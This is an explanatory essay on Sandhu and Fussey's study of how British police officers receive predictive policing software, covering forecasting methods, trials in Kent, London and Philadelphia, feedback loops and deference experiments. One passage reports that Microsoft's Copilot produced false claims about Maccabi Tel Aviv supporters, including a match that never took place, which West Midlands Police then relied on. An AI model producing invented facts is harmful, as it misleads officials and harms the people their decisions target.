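# Pete Fussey and Ajay Sandhu on how police adopt predictive policing software

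## What did Sandhu and Fussey set out to learn, and how?

Predictive policing uses statistical software and past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can direct their work accordingly. Forces in the United States and Britain took it up in the early 2010s, and most of the argument since then has been about how accurate the forecasts are and whether they repeat old biases. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, asked what police officers do with a forecast once they have it. The title comes from a Chief Inspector's phrase for using a smartphone app to direct patrols, much as Uber directs its drivers.

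Ajay Sandhu is a criminologist at Toronto Metropolitan University. He studies how officers use new tools while the rules for those tools lag behind, according to the university's *Technology adoption and regulation in policing* (2023). Pete Fussey, a sociologist then at the University of Essex, works on surveillance and human rights. He led the independent academic review of the London police's facial recognition trials, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Pete Fussey*. Their research was part of a larger programme on big data and human rights. The University of Essex's *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology* page lists the programme's main grant as £5 million from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science in the UK.

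### From hotspot maps to forecasts

In the 1990s New York's police adopted CompStat (short for Compare Statistics), a management tool that transit police officer Jack Maple had developed. Officers logged incidents on a computer and analysts plotted them on maps. The maps showed hotspots (small areas where recorded crime clusters), and commanders could send patrols there.

A map of this kind describes the past, but a simple calculation can turn it into a forecast. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), an assessment for London's Metropolitan Police Service (MPS), describes one such method. The force's own analysts laid a grid of 250-metre squares over each borough. A crime from the past week counted three times, one from the week before twice, and one from the week before that once. Crimes also counted for more the nearer they were to a square.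 The analysts added up the weights for each square and highlighted the ten highest-scoring squares. The reasoning is that many crimes, especially burglary, tend to recur soon and close by.

Bryant and colleagues also warn that "prediction" is a misleading word for the result. If the software gives a square a 0.46 probability of a burglary during a shift, most such shifts will have no burglary even when the model is working properly, so officers who expect predictions to come true will often be disappointed.

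PredPol, the American product that dominated the market when Sandhu and Fussey wrote, needs only the type, place and time of past crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the method, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. (Two of them co-founded PredPol.) The software divides a district into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in each box *n* at time *t*:

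λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, estimated from the previous 365 days of records. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the box, with crime i occurring at time tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate at once, and ω sets how fast that increase fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. Every day the software re-estimates these quantities from the latest records, ranks the boxes and maps the top 20 for each shift.

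HunchLab, a rival product, uses many more kinds of data. In Element 84's *Why We Sold HunchLab*, its maker, Azavea, describes combining crime history with the time of year, day of the week, lighting, weather and distance to bars. Sandhu and Fussey add transport hubs and the schedules of sporting events, and a promotional brochure by Azavea also lists "socioeconomic indicators". PredPol's designers, by contrast, stressed that their algorithm uses no demographic data such as the race of offenders.

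Both products forecast where crime is likely to happen. Other software forecasts who is likely to be involved, and the best-known example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List. According to The Markup (2021), it used an algorithm to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gun violence. A wrong forecast about a place wastes a patrol or brings unwanted attention to everyone on a street, while one about a person affects that individual specifically. Sandhu and Fussey's definition and interviews cover both kinds of software, so it is sometimes hard to tell which kind a participant means.

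### Why reformers wanted less discretion

No police force can deal with every offence, so officers use discretion, which is the freedom to decide where to go, whom to stop and what to record as a crime. Sandhu and Fussey describe the officer as a gatekeeper because an incident usually enters the criminal justice system only if the officer treats it as a crime. Officers make most of these choices where no supervisor can see them, and mistakes and prejudices can go uncorrected for years.

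Body-worn cameras are one response, since they let other people examine a decision afterwards. Forecasting software intervenes earlier, with a prompt, meaning an instruction or suggestion such as to patrol a particular hotspot. It is part of intelligence-led policing, an effort since the late 1990s to replace hunches with data. PredPol's makers also argued that their software could reduce discrimination by taking certain decisions away from biased humans. British forces were facing budget cuts too, which made them interested in a tool that might let them put fewer officers in better places.

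The argument about bias has a problem. The software makes its forecasts from police records, which are partly a product of officers' discretion. PredPol's formula cannot distinguish a box with more crime from one where police record more of the crime that occurs.

### What happened in Kent

Kent Police was the first force in England and Wales to introduce predictive policing software. It began a four-month trial of PredPol in Medway, in north Kent, in December 2012, and police there changed their patrols daily to follow the forecasts, as The Independent's *The real Minority Report?* reported at the time. Street violence fell by 6%. The force extended the system across the county in April 2013, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. KentOnline puts the price at £100,000 a year.

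The six per cent figure is weak evidence because it covers only four months in one area, with no comparison area reported, and ordinary variation could account for it. The events of a single night seem to have persuaded officers more. A sergeant in Medway told his constables to drive to the places the algorithm suggested, even when this went against their local knowledge. There they found a mother and child who had been sexually assaulted, and they later arrested a suspect nearby.

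Mohler and colleagues ran a more careful test in two other parts of Kent, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, early in 2013. Each day the software and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift in each division. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on this, working mainly from the homes, workplaces and associates of known offenders. No patrols went to the boxes, so police activity could not affect the results. The software's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 0.1%. The software had a real advantage, but more than nine in ten crimes still happened outside its boxes.

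Better forecasts do not necessarily reduce crime, and a test without patrols cannot show whether they do. In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues sent patrols to boxes chosen by the software on some days and by analysts on others, at random. They estimate that an average level of patrolling in the software's boxes cut crime by 7.4% compared with no patrols there. Patrols in the analysts' boxes had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the two estimates differ by less than one standard error, so the trial does not establish that patrolling the software's boxes reduced crime more than patrolling the analysts' boxes.

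Kent had the same trouble. Recorded crime rose in the first year, which police attributed to officers not knowing how to use the system. Bryant and colleagues analysed some 21,000 observations from 2014 and 2015 and found that the time officers spent in the boxes varied widely, with a mean of 30 minutes in a 12-hour shift and a standard deviation of 42 minutes. The force dropped PredPol in March 2018. Superintendent John Phillips said that the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but that it was harder to show that the force had used this information to reduce crime.

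Sandhu and Fussey mention Kent in a note, as an early example of the opposition they found among officers. The public record supports this only in part. Kent Police cited a review of cost and effectiveness and a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses. The chairman of the Kent Police Federation, which represents officers, called the software "really useful" and said that officers had less time to use it. Neither statement describes officers resisting the forecasts themselves. The case does show that a force can buy forecasting software that outperforms its own analyst and still be unable to say, five years later, what its officers achieved with it.

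### The gap in the research

Sandhu and Fussey sort criticism of predictive policing into four kinds. Critics doubted that past data are a good guide to the future. They objected that companies keep their algorithms secret, which prevents outsiders from checking them. They argued that biased records produce biased forecasts. Some also asked whether officers would accept the software at all, but there was little evidence from officers themselves. Sandhu and Fussey therefore wanted to learn how officers understand the software's prompts and how far they intend to follow them.

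Bryant and colleagues had already summarised a set of student dissertations from 2014 in which between a third and two thirds of the London officers surveyed were sceptical. The sceptics tended to be more experienced and less senior. Their most common complaint was that the boxes fell where they already expected crime or, when they didn't, that few crimes turned up. In a police survey the following year, with about 100 self-selected respondents, 56% judged the forecasts inaccurate or no better than earlier methods. These surveys were small and uneven, but they suggest that officers' doubts were widespread in London some years before Sandhu and Fussey began. Surveys of this sort cannot show how an officer reasons from doubting a forecast to deciding where to drive.

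### Who they interviewed, and how

Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four major UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. They recruited interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each contact leads to others, starting with senior staff at each force's headquarters. Two forces invited the researchers in and then helped them gain access to the other two. The researchers also sat on police ethics panels and attended workshops and roundtables on digital technology, which helped them learn the vocabulary and identify people who knew the tools.

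Thirty-two of the participants were white men and eight were white women, aged from their mid-20s to their early 60s. Some did frontline work, criminal investigation or dispatch, and others worked in counterterrorism or gathered intelligence from social media. Sandhu and Fussey also interviewed data analysts, the officers in charge of strategy and ethical guidelines, and developers of the software. This range of jobs is a strength because it includes both the people who design the prompts and the people who are supposed to obey them.

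Sandhu and Fussey based the conversations on three questions: what predictive policing is and whether the participant had ever used such a technology, what its benefits and limitations are, and how the participant intended to address the limitations. They recorded the formal interviews and also talked to people informally during operations and social events, though they do not quote those conversations directly. They then coded the material, marking passages by the themes that emerged, and repeated this until they could make consistent claims. They used follow-up interviews to clarify what people had meant. They found no significant differences between the four forces, so they report them together.

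Some features of this design could make officers look more critical than they are. The third question presupposes that the software has limitations. Sandhu and Fussey call their participants ideal because so many collect and analyse crime data, but such people know the faults of police records far better than the average patrol constable. This may partly explain why they report that "many" officers understand the problems with input data. Recruitment through headquarters could have the opposite effect, since a senior gatekeeper has some reason to recommend colleagues who like the project.

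The first question asked about experience with the technology, but Sandhu and Fussey do not say how many of the 40 had used any. They also do not say how many held each view, writing instead of "many", "some" and "several", so a view held by two officers can look much the same as one held by twenty. They do not claim that their findings are generalisable or objective, which is usual for interpretive research of this kind, so readers cannot treat the article as an estimate of opinion in British policing.

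The study also does not show what officers did on patrol, because its evidence is what people said. The researchers gathered observations during the fieldwork but do not analyse them here. The same fieldwork contributed to a companion article based on 57 interviews. Every dated quotation comes from October or November 2017, when these forces were still designing and trying out their software, so many participants were describing how they expected to treat a forecast.

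## What did developers, managers and officers say about the software?

The people who planned or built the software were the keenest on it. The most prominent of them in Sandhu and Fussey's interviews was a Chief Inspector who had taken part in trials of predictive tools and was helping to develop a new one for his force. In October 2017 he said the police had always had "a problem getting police officers to be where we need them". He thought better crime maps would put officers close to likely crimes, save costly driving, and let them step in before anyone was seriously harmed.

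### The uberization plan

The Chief Inspector wanted the software on officers' smartphones. Each hotspot would have a geo-fence, a virtual boundary on a digital map, and the phone would alert any officer who came near it. Once the officer tapped the screen to accept the job, the app would give directions to the hotspot, some information about it and perhaps a task, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. The Chief Inspector also expected the phones to show officers whom they should be dealing with, so his plan went beyond forecasting places.

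He called this the "uberization of policing" in several interviews. Uber drivers receive a request on their phones, accept it and follow the directions. He imagined patrol officers working in much the same way, with an algorithm deciding where and when they went. Many other participants made similar comparisons.

Sandhu and Fussey think police work only partly resembles app-based gig work. Officers do not take payment from the people they serve, they are not independent contractors for a private company, and they cannot start or stop work by signing in or out of an app. The similarity is limited to using smartphones and algorithms to send officers to places and give them tasks, which is a less radical change than other researchers describe in transport or healthcare.

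The comparison with Uber also fails because officers have less reason to follow their app. They draw the same salary if they ignore it, while Uber drivers who ignore theirs earn nothing. Drivers also know that a passenger is waiting, but officers who go to a hotspot will usually find no crime in progress. The Chief Inspector would have to give his officers some other reason to follow the prompts.

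Sandhu and Fussey describe the software developers as "near-evangelical". In November 2017, one repeatedly argued for leaving decisions to algorithms and stressed that police work guided by algorithms would be unbiased. But a developer they interviewed the same month said that ethics came up "pretty much every time we talk about our work", and worried that old police intelligence, from 1995 for example, was probably racially biased. Some designers and developers expected software to replace most of officers' discretion, but accepted that police work is too varied for all of it to disappear.

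### Points for following prompts

In separate interviews, the Chief Inspector and a software developer both expected officers to be reluctant to take detailed instructions from software. Both suggested gamification, or awarding officers points and recognition for following prompts. An officer would earn a point for arriving at a hotspot and another for completing a task there, such as checking on a convenience store with a history of robberies. The force would publish the scores so that officers could compare them, and senior officers would praise the highest scorers.

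The games were meant to change where officers drove. The Chief Inspector said that officers liked driving, headed for city centres and kept to the main, faster roads, so they missed the hotspots on side roads. "Our games nudge their behaviour towards these spots," he said. Sandhu and Fussey report no results from these games.

He may well have been right about the roads. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a force that mapped its patrols and found that officers never drove down certain roads and spent a lot of time in the police station. The force then used briefings rather than points to encourage officers to drive through villages and along back roads.

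In April 2020 Thames Valley Police introduced an app quite like the one the Chief Inspector had in mind. According to the College of Policing's *Crime hot spots mobile phone app* (2023), it finds hotspots of serious violence near the officer and gives directions to one within three clicks. It can show why the area is a hotspot, and it records how long the officer stays and whether the patrol is on foot or in a vehicle. The force has praised its "top performers", which is close to the Chief Inspector's idea of recognition, though the College does not mention points.

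The Thames Valley Violence Prevention Partnership's *What Works* describes two randomised trials of this app between 2021 and 2024. In the first, officers from a Joint Operations Unit patrolled small hexagonal areas, each about the size of seven football pitches. Patrolling rose significantly, but the fall in crime was not statistically significant. In the second, local officers covered larger areas, again with no significant fall in crime, and the partnership suspects that they might have patrolled these areas even without the app. So an app can change where officers go, at least in a specialist unit. It may have made little difference to local officers, which fits the first complaint Sandhu and Fussey heard.

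### "We knew that"

Many officers said they learned nothing new from the software. An inspector in charge of a specialised gangs unit said in November 2017 that prediction was "not rocket science" and that anyone in that job could do it unaided by looking at past crime trends. In October 2017, the head of a digital policing unit found some of the forecasts interesting but others useless, responding "Well, no shit!" to one that retail theft would be concentrated in shopping malls.

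A detective inspector used almost the same words. She had tried software for tackling domestic violence, and it recommended that she focus on people and places she already expected to be involved because of their recent criminal history. She laughed that this made her sound old-fashioned, and accepted that such tools might help officers, but she had not found them helpful yet. Her account deserves particular weight because she is the only quoted critic whom Sandhu and Fussey specifically describe as having tried the software.

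Officers in an intelligence unit, whom the researchers interviewed as a group, explained that the software could only reproduce information officers had already given it. An officer with experience in data analytics added that police data reflect how officers categorise crime rather than what crime occurs. For example, when an officer lets someone off with a warning, the software may have no record of a crime to learn from.

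Specialist officers also said that the software struggles to forecast crimes that victims often don't report, because these crimes are under-represented in the input data. This reliance on recorded crime is also why the forecasts can seem obvious to specialists, who already know about the crimes in the records. Some also took the enthusiasm for software personally, including a domestic violence specialist who felt disrespected by the idea that his knowledge of local communities was being "replaced by a machine".

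Senior officers had doubts too. In November 2017 the head of a digital policing unit could not imagine the police ever taking an answer from a machine and deciding to "just blindly go and do that". As the senior investigator of a serious offence, this person would be unhappy to follow a line of inquiry that came purely from a computer. That is a sensible worry about an investigation, but it applies less to a 20-minute foot patrol, where a wrong forecast costs little. (Someone with this job title appears four times in the article, and Sandhu and Fussey do not say whether it is always the same person.)

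Independent evidence gives the complaint some support. Bryant and colleagues tested four forecasting products in Reading and Slough in early 2015. The products did best on theft from the person, such as pickpocketing, in Reading, where they correctly forecast between 13% and 54% of offences. They forecast at most 5% of burglaries there. The evaluators examined one product closely and found that a large proportion of its correct forecasts of these thefts fell within one of the town's main shopping areas, which any local officer could have named. The timing was perhaps less obvious, since just over half of the correct forecasts were for the night shift, after 11pm. Reading had only 81 such thefts during the test, so these figures are rough.

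But officers can overestimate what they know. According to the College of Policing, the force that mapped its patrols also found that it was not always more efficient to send officers to the places they identified as hotspots. Mohler and colleagues found that in Kent the software predicted crime better than the police's own analyst. The gangs inspector's predictions might have been as good as the software's, but nobody compared them.

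*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) reports the same complaint in Philadelphia. Researchers spent just over 100 eight-hour shifts riding with officers patrolling areas HunchLab had selected. One officer told them to ask street officers where the boxes should go, because "they know where crime is". Another, who had worked in her district for several years, liked the forecasts because they occasionally took her down streets she had never patrolled. Two others complained that the software had sent them to roughly the same place three nights in a row, though no violent crime happened there. Officers objected both to forecasts that matched their expectations and to forecasts that did not, so it is unclear what kind would have satisfied them.

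Officers' patrols in London are consistent with this. In the student dissertations that Bryant and colleagues summarise, officers patrolled forecast areas more often and for longer when they already considered those areas hotspots.

### Biased records

The second complaint was that biased data would produce biased forecasts. An officer working on a digital policing project gave the clearest example in October 2017. The officer said that "we disproportionately stop and search young black men", so software that used stop-and-search records to forecast whom to target would disproportionately pick out young black men. The officer did not say that any force used these records this way. PredPol, for example, uses records of crimes, not stops. The example is most relevant to software that forecasts which people will be involved in crime.

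Many participants also recognised the danger of a feedback loop, in which patrols generate records that lead to more patrols. One particularly sceptical officer said in November 2017 that "hotspots get hotter". Several acknowledged that officers' choices help produce the forecasts.

This complaint is in some tension with the first one. If the forecasts are both biased and obvious to officers, what officers already know may be biased in the same way.

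### Remedies that were not ready

Most participants admitted that their organisations had not dealt with biased forecasts. They had three main ideas for doing so.

A data analyst suggested in October 2017 that police might "throw out old data" if it reflected racial bias. He did not expect this to happen, because police organisations were "obsessed with hoarding as much data as possible". Discarding old data would also help less than it seems, because PredPol and the Metropolitan Police's own method both relied on recent crimes. Losing records from the 1990s would not noticeably change their predictions, and recent stop-and-search records would still reflect any current bias among officers.

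The head of a digital policing unit preferred to add a second algorithm that would remove bias from the first one's forecasts, and claimed to be building one with a team of data scientists. Sandhu and Fussey say that data scientists already know how to reweight variables to reduce bias, but that the police had not put this into practice. To correct a forecast, the designers also need some idea of what an unbiased one would look like, and police records alone cannot provide it. In *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a briefing paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence and security think tank, Babuta and Oswald warn that trying to "fix" bias as a data problem may distract people from asking whether the police should use a predictive system at all.

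Other participants hoped that officers would correct biased forecasts. The head of a digital policing unit said that officers would be trained to be critical of the software, so that they did not take hotspots as "gospel" and remained in charge of where they went. This training was also still only planned. Relying on officers in this way reverses supporters' original argument for the software, which was that forecasts would reduce the influence of biased officers.

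Police training has not obviously moved in that direction since. In its slides on how to run hotspot patrols, the College of Policing (2026) says training is meant to improve understanding and get "buy-in", and technology is meant to direct patrols, monitor compliance and record activity. Officers who understand a forecast better may question it more, but the College emphasises getting them to take part.

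### How officers said they would resist

The most sceptical officers said they would ignore or even manipulate the software until somebody dealt with the bias. Some would switch it off and decide for themselves where and when to patrol. This would be easy with the kind of app that forces now use to track hotspot patrols. Officers have to activate it themselves, according to the College of Policing's *Technologies* (2022), and some forces found that phones in low-power mode disabled it. A manager might notice a missing patrol but could not easily tell a refusal from a technical problem.

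Other officers knew about the plan to award points and said they would turn the software on but rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey call this "gaming" the gamification. They do not explain how an officer would collect points this way, and it would be difficult under the Chief Inspector's scheme because the first point was for arriving at the hotspot. The second point would be easier to get. The College of Policing found that few forces use technology to assess what officers do inside a hotspot, so an officer could drive there, wait a while and leave.

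Some officers said they would use their discretion to decide how far to follow the software on patrol. It is debatable whether this counts as resistance. The Chief Inspector would have seen it as a failure of his plan, but it is more or less what the head of a digital policing unit intended to train officers to do.

These are nearly all stated intentions, some about tools that the forces were still developing. The evidence for them is thinner than the evidence for the complaints, because Sandhu and Fussey describe all of this resistance in a single paragraph, without quoting any of the officers or giving their ranks. Few British officers had used such software for long. Babuta and Oswald found that UK forces had made only limited use of predictive mapping, often in short trials that did not lead to full deployment.

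Many officers who had the software made little use of it. In the Metropolitan Police's 2015 survey, which Bryant and colleagues report, 23% of respondents used the maps every shift, and 52% used them only sporadically or not at all. Low use is poor evidence that officers distrust the forecasts, because they had other reasons for it that were unrelated to bias. A significant proportion of those in the student dissertations thought they had too few staff to patrol the boxes properly, and in some places use declined, possibly because new leaders seemed to have other priorities. In Philadelphia, an officer with ten jobs waiting sarcastically told one of Ratcliffe and colleagues' researchers, "So I'm really gonna patrol that grid area". Officers there also became angry when they thought the experiment stopped them from answering calls and supporting their colleagues.

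Sandhu and Fussey write in the abstract that officers expressed reluctance to use the software "in a few cases", but in the conclusion that distrust in some cases inspires "elaborate attempts to resist predictive instructions". The abstract is closer to what they report. "Attempts" suggests that officers had already acted, but most were saying what they would do, and switching off an app or leaving it on and ignoring it is not elaborate. The claim that many officers were sceptical has much better support, because the quotations come from people in several jobs and ranks, including some who were responsible for introducing the software.

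## Does officers' judgement defeat the claim that the software is objective?

Sandhu and Fussey use the officers' scepticism to challenge the vendors' claim that calculation removes human bias. They argue that officers' discretion shapes the input data and that officers then decide which prompts to follow. Because people make choices both before and after the calculation, the algorithm cannot make police work objective.

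Officers' use of judgement is a good argument against the idea that software replaces human judgement, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that software reduces the influence of judgement. If officers followed seven prompts out of ten, the software would determine where they went most of the time. Sandhu and Fussey show that officers intend to keep some discretion, but did not measure how much.

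"Objective" is also ambiguous, since it can mean consistent or accurate. The calculation is consistent because the same records produce the same ranking whoever is on shift, which is a real advantage over hunches. But if the records are skewed, the ranking will be consistently wrong. Vendors who promise unbiased policing need the forecasts to be accurate as well as consistent.

### The officer as "cyborg"

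Sandhu and Fussey think that many critics share the vendors' assumption that officers simply follow the software. Critics who concentrate on flawed mathematics imply that better mathematics would produce better policing. Sandhu and Fussey prefer a techno-social view, in which a technology's effects depend on the people and organisations using it as well as on its design. They therefore want researchers to study what influences deference, or how far officers follow a prompt instead of their own judgement.

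On this view, the software augments police work rather than automating it. Sandhu and Fussey compare the officer to a "cyborg", a merging of human and machine. The officer uses the software to analyse crime data, then decides how far to follow the result.

"Augments" fits awkwardly with Fussey and Sandhu's own interviews, because software extends officers' abilities only if it gives them something they lack, and many participants said they learned nothing new from it. The techno-social view itself has better support. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, cite a comparison of similar forecasting systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart as easily from their system's recommendations. The researchers who made the comparison attributed this to differences in administrative culture.

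### How forecasts can confirm themselves

Skewed input data do more harm when a feedback loop reinforces the skew with each new forecast. The best-known demonstration is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To compare police records with actual crime, they chose drug offences, for which a national health survey provides a separate estimate. They applied the survey to a simulated population matching the demographics of Oakland, California. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

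Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police at black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. Finally, they simulated the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra records back in. The algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

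PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes. It told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that these "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that records of any crime depend partly on police attention and on how readily residents report it.

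The 20% figure is an assumption, and patrols probably add less to burglary records than to drug possession records, because victims often report burglaries themselves while police mostly have to discover drug possession. The Oakland study shows how a feedback loop can work, but it is a poor guide to how strong one would be for the burglary forecasts that British forces tried.

In an invented example, areas A and B each have 100 offences a month. Police have one extra patrol, and they record 60 offences in the area where it goes and 40 in the other. In the first month they happen to send it to A. Police then record more crime in A, so the software sends the patrol there again, and the same happens every month. After a year police have recorded 720 offences in A and 480 in B, although each area had 1,200. The forecasts look accurate because police keep recording more crime in A.

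Suppose that officers ignore half the prompts and divide those patrols evenly between the two areas. A then gets three quarters of all patrols. Police record 55 offences a month there (three quarters of 60 plus a quarter of 40) and 45 in B, so the monthly gap falls from 20 to 10. A still has more recorded offences, so the software keeps selecting it. If the officers' judgement also favours A, they go there whether they follow the software or not, and the gap stays at 20.

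More generally, if officers ignore a share *r* of the prompts, and choose A on a share *q* of those occasions, the monthly gap is:

20 × [1 − 2r(1 − q)]

If officers ignore half the prompts, the gap closes only if *q* is zero, meaning they go to B every time they ignore the software. Resistance helps only to the extent that officers' judgement differs from the records.

The loop can also hide a real difference in crime. If B had 140 offences a month and police still recorded 40% of them, the records would show 56, fewer than the 60 in A. B would need more than 150 offences before the patrol moved there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show why software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

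Predictions can be skewed even when the records are unbiased at the start. In *25 years of Technology use in Policing*, Ugwudike describes an experiment with Chapman and Grylls that used unbiased synthetic data. Once some areas had shown more crime than others, the algorithm kept marking them as high-risk even after their crime rates returned to normal. The algorithm's designers had assumed that each crime soon triggers another nearby.

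The feedback loop also does not always work against the people critics expect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore. When the simulation used records of all crimes, most scenarios assigned a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, but in most scenarios it amplified bias faster. The comparison matters because police without forecasting software still have to decide where to patrol. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts often used the same records, in many cases with discriminatory results.

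### Correcting bias with the same discretion

The participants who wanted officers to correct biased forecasts were relying on the same discretion that helped to produce the bias. Officers who stop a disproportionate number of young black men may see nothing wrong with a forecast based on those stops, because it matches what they expect. The officers who said "we knew that" were complaining that the forecasts matched what they already expected. If they were right, *q* in the example is close to 1, and ignoring the software would change little.

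Sandhu and Fussey accept that discretion can allow officers to stereotype, but they do not work out what this means when an officer overrides a forecast. González, De Martini and colleagues ran a related experiment in which Colombian police used figures on reported crime to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol. Some officers ignored differences in reporting rates, and many others allowed for them only when the arithmetic was easy. As a result, they overestimated crime in groups whose crimes were more likely to be reported.

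In an experiment registered as *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, González and colleagues tested whether software would help officers. They randomly gave officers recommendations from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, recommendations from one that did not, or none at all. The corrected algorithm failed to improve predictions because the officers who neglected reporting rates overrode it, and so their judgement put back an error that the software had removed.

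The best defence of officers' discretion is their local knowledge, and an exercise of this kind leaves little room for it. An officer may know about a victim who will not make a report, or a feud that has not yet led to a crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues point out that an algorithm might treat two street corners near bus stops and all-night takeaways as alike, while a local officer knows who waits for which bus. In Philadelphia, officers complained that after a homicide just outside a forecast area, the software did not move the area to cover it. They seem to have expected further shootings, and research confirms that retaliatory shootings happen nearby soon afterwards. Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Use-Cases*, interviewed 40 employees of Police Scotland, who had a related fear that turning police work into data could undervalue important parts of it.

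But not everything an officer knows is independent of the records. Years of patrolling the same hotspots leave an officer with an impression of them, but those patrols also helped to create the records. That impression may feel like experience to the officer, as may what a victim says in confidence, which is independent of the records.

### Do officers really resist?

Sandhu and Fussey mostly recorded officers' intentions to resist, but researchers in Philadelphia rode with officers and could watch what they did. The ride-alongs were part of a randomised experiment in 2015 and 2016, with one three-month phase for property crime and another for violent crime. For each shift, the HunchLab software picked three forecast areas in each district, each 500 feet square. In each phase, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five. One group patrolled as usual. In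 the second, officers learned of the forecast areas at roll call and patrolled them when they could. The other two groups also had a car dedicated to the forecast areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

The officers had doubts similar to those in Britain, and some had stronger ones. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Yet the department accepted ordinary crime maps drawn from the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps left officers to interpret the past for themselves, while the forecasts came with instructions about where to go.

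Despite their complaints, officers in the dedicated cars patrolled the forecast areas "vigorously", in the researchers' words. Some found the patrols useful. Besides the officer who discovered unfamiliar streets, others said they talked to residents more than usual and gathered intelligence. So officers can doubt a forecast and still follow it, although these officers had a specific assignment and often a researcher in the back seat.

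Selten and colleagues tested deference more directly, in an online experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and, in each, chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers designed one location to fit officers' professional judgement and the other to go against it. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to escape by motorway, so the location near the motorway fitted their judgement. Some recommendations, chosen at random, came with an explanation.

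Officers trusted recommendations more when these matched their own judgement, and were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. Explaining the recommendations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, and warn that officers will not correct a system's errors when they would make the same ones. The experiment did not test this warning, because none of its recommendations was deliberately biased, but the warning follows naturally from the result and agrees with the Colombian findings.

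Selten and colleagues also overstate their finding when they write that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for matching recommendations and 4.9 for conflicting ones, so even conflicting advice scored above the midpoint of 4. This looks more like a mild preference for matching advice than resistance to conflicting advice.

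A later experiment also casts doubt on explanations as a remedy. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), researchers showed explanations of a predictive policing system's output to retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and images raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

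Police in England recently trusted a machine too much. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Iannacci and Karanasios, 2026) describes how West Midlands Police used Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. Copilot produced false information about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, including a match against West Ham that never took place. The force used such material to justify keeping the supporters away, and senior officers repeated it to a safety group and to MPs. The chair of a parliamentary committee said that information showing the fans to be high-risk "was trusted without proper scrutiny".

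The Copilot case shows that officers who are sceptical of one kind of software may not be sceptical of another, though it is not direct evidence about crime forecasts because Copilot is a general-purpose assistant. Iannacci and Karanasios also warn of uncritical reliance on AI, based on their own research with English forces, which they had not yet published when they wrote.

### How software shapes discretion

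Fussey's work on facial recognition shows more deference to software than his article with Sandhu would suggest. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2020) combines observations from police trials in London and South Wales. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an operator to possible matches. The operator then decides whether to have officers stop the person.

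In London, operators judged 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to act on, and identity checks confirmed only about a third of those. When operators disagreed about whether to intervene, they always ended up doing so. Fussey and colleagues call deference to the software "largely habitual". They also saw its design influence decisions. The software gave each alert a similarity score, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards stopping someone. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the scores, but the scores regularly seemed to affect them anyway. Boredom may also have contributed, since alerts were rare and gave operators some relief from hours of watching a screen.

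Officers did not always defer to the software. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, operators accepted only 78 of its 2,632 alerts. Frequent and obvious errors seem to make people sceptical quickly. Police also shaped the software's results by choosing who went on the watchlist and, in South Wales, by raising the score needed for an alert. Fussey and colleagues therefore prefer to call the technology "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition. Officers still exercise discretion, but the software has already directed their suspicion towards a particular person.

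The difference from predictive policing may be what officers know beforehand. Patrol officers usually have an opinion about where crime happens, so they can compare a forecast with it. An operator has no opinion about a stranger in a crowd and little time to form one. If that explains the difference, officers will defer to forecasts about people they have never met, or districts they have just joined, more than the experienced specialists Sandhu and Fussey interviewed expected to.

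## Who answers for a decision that software has prompted?

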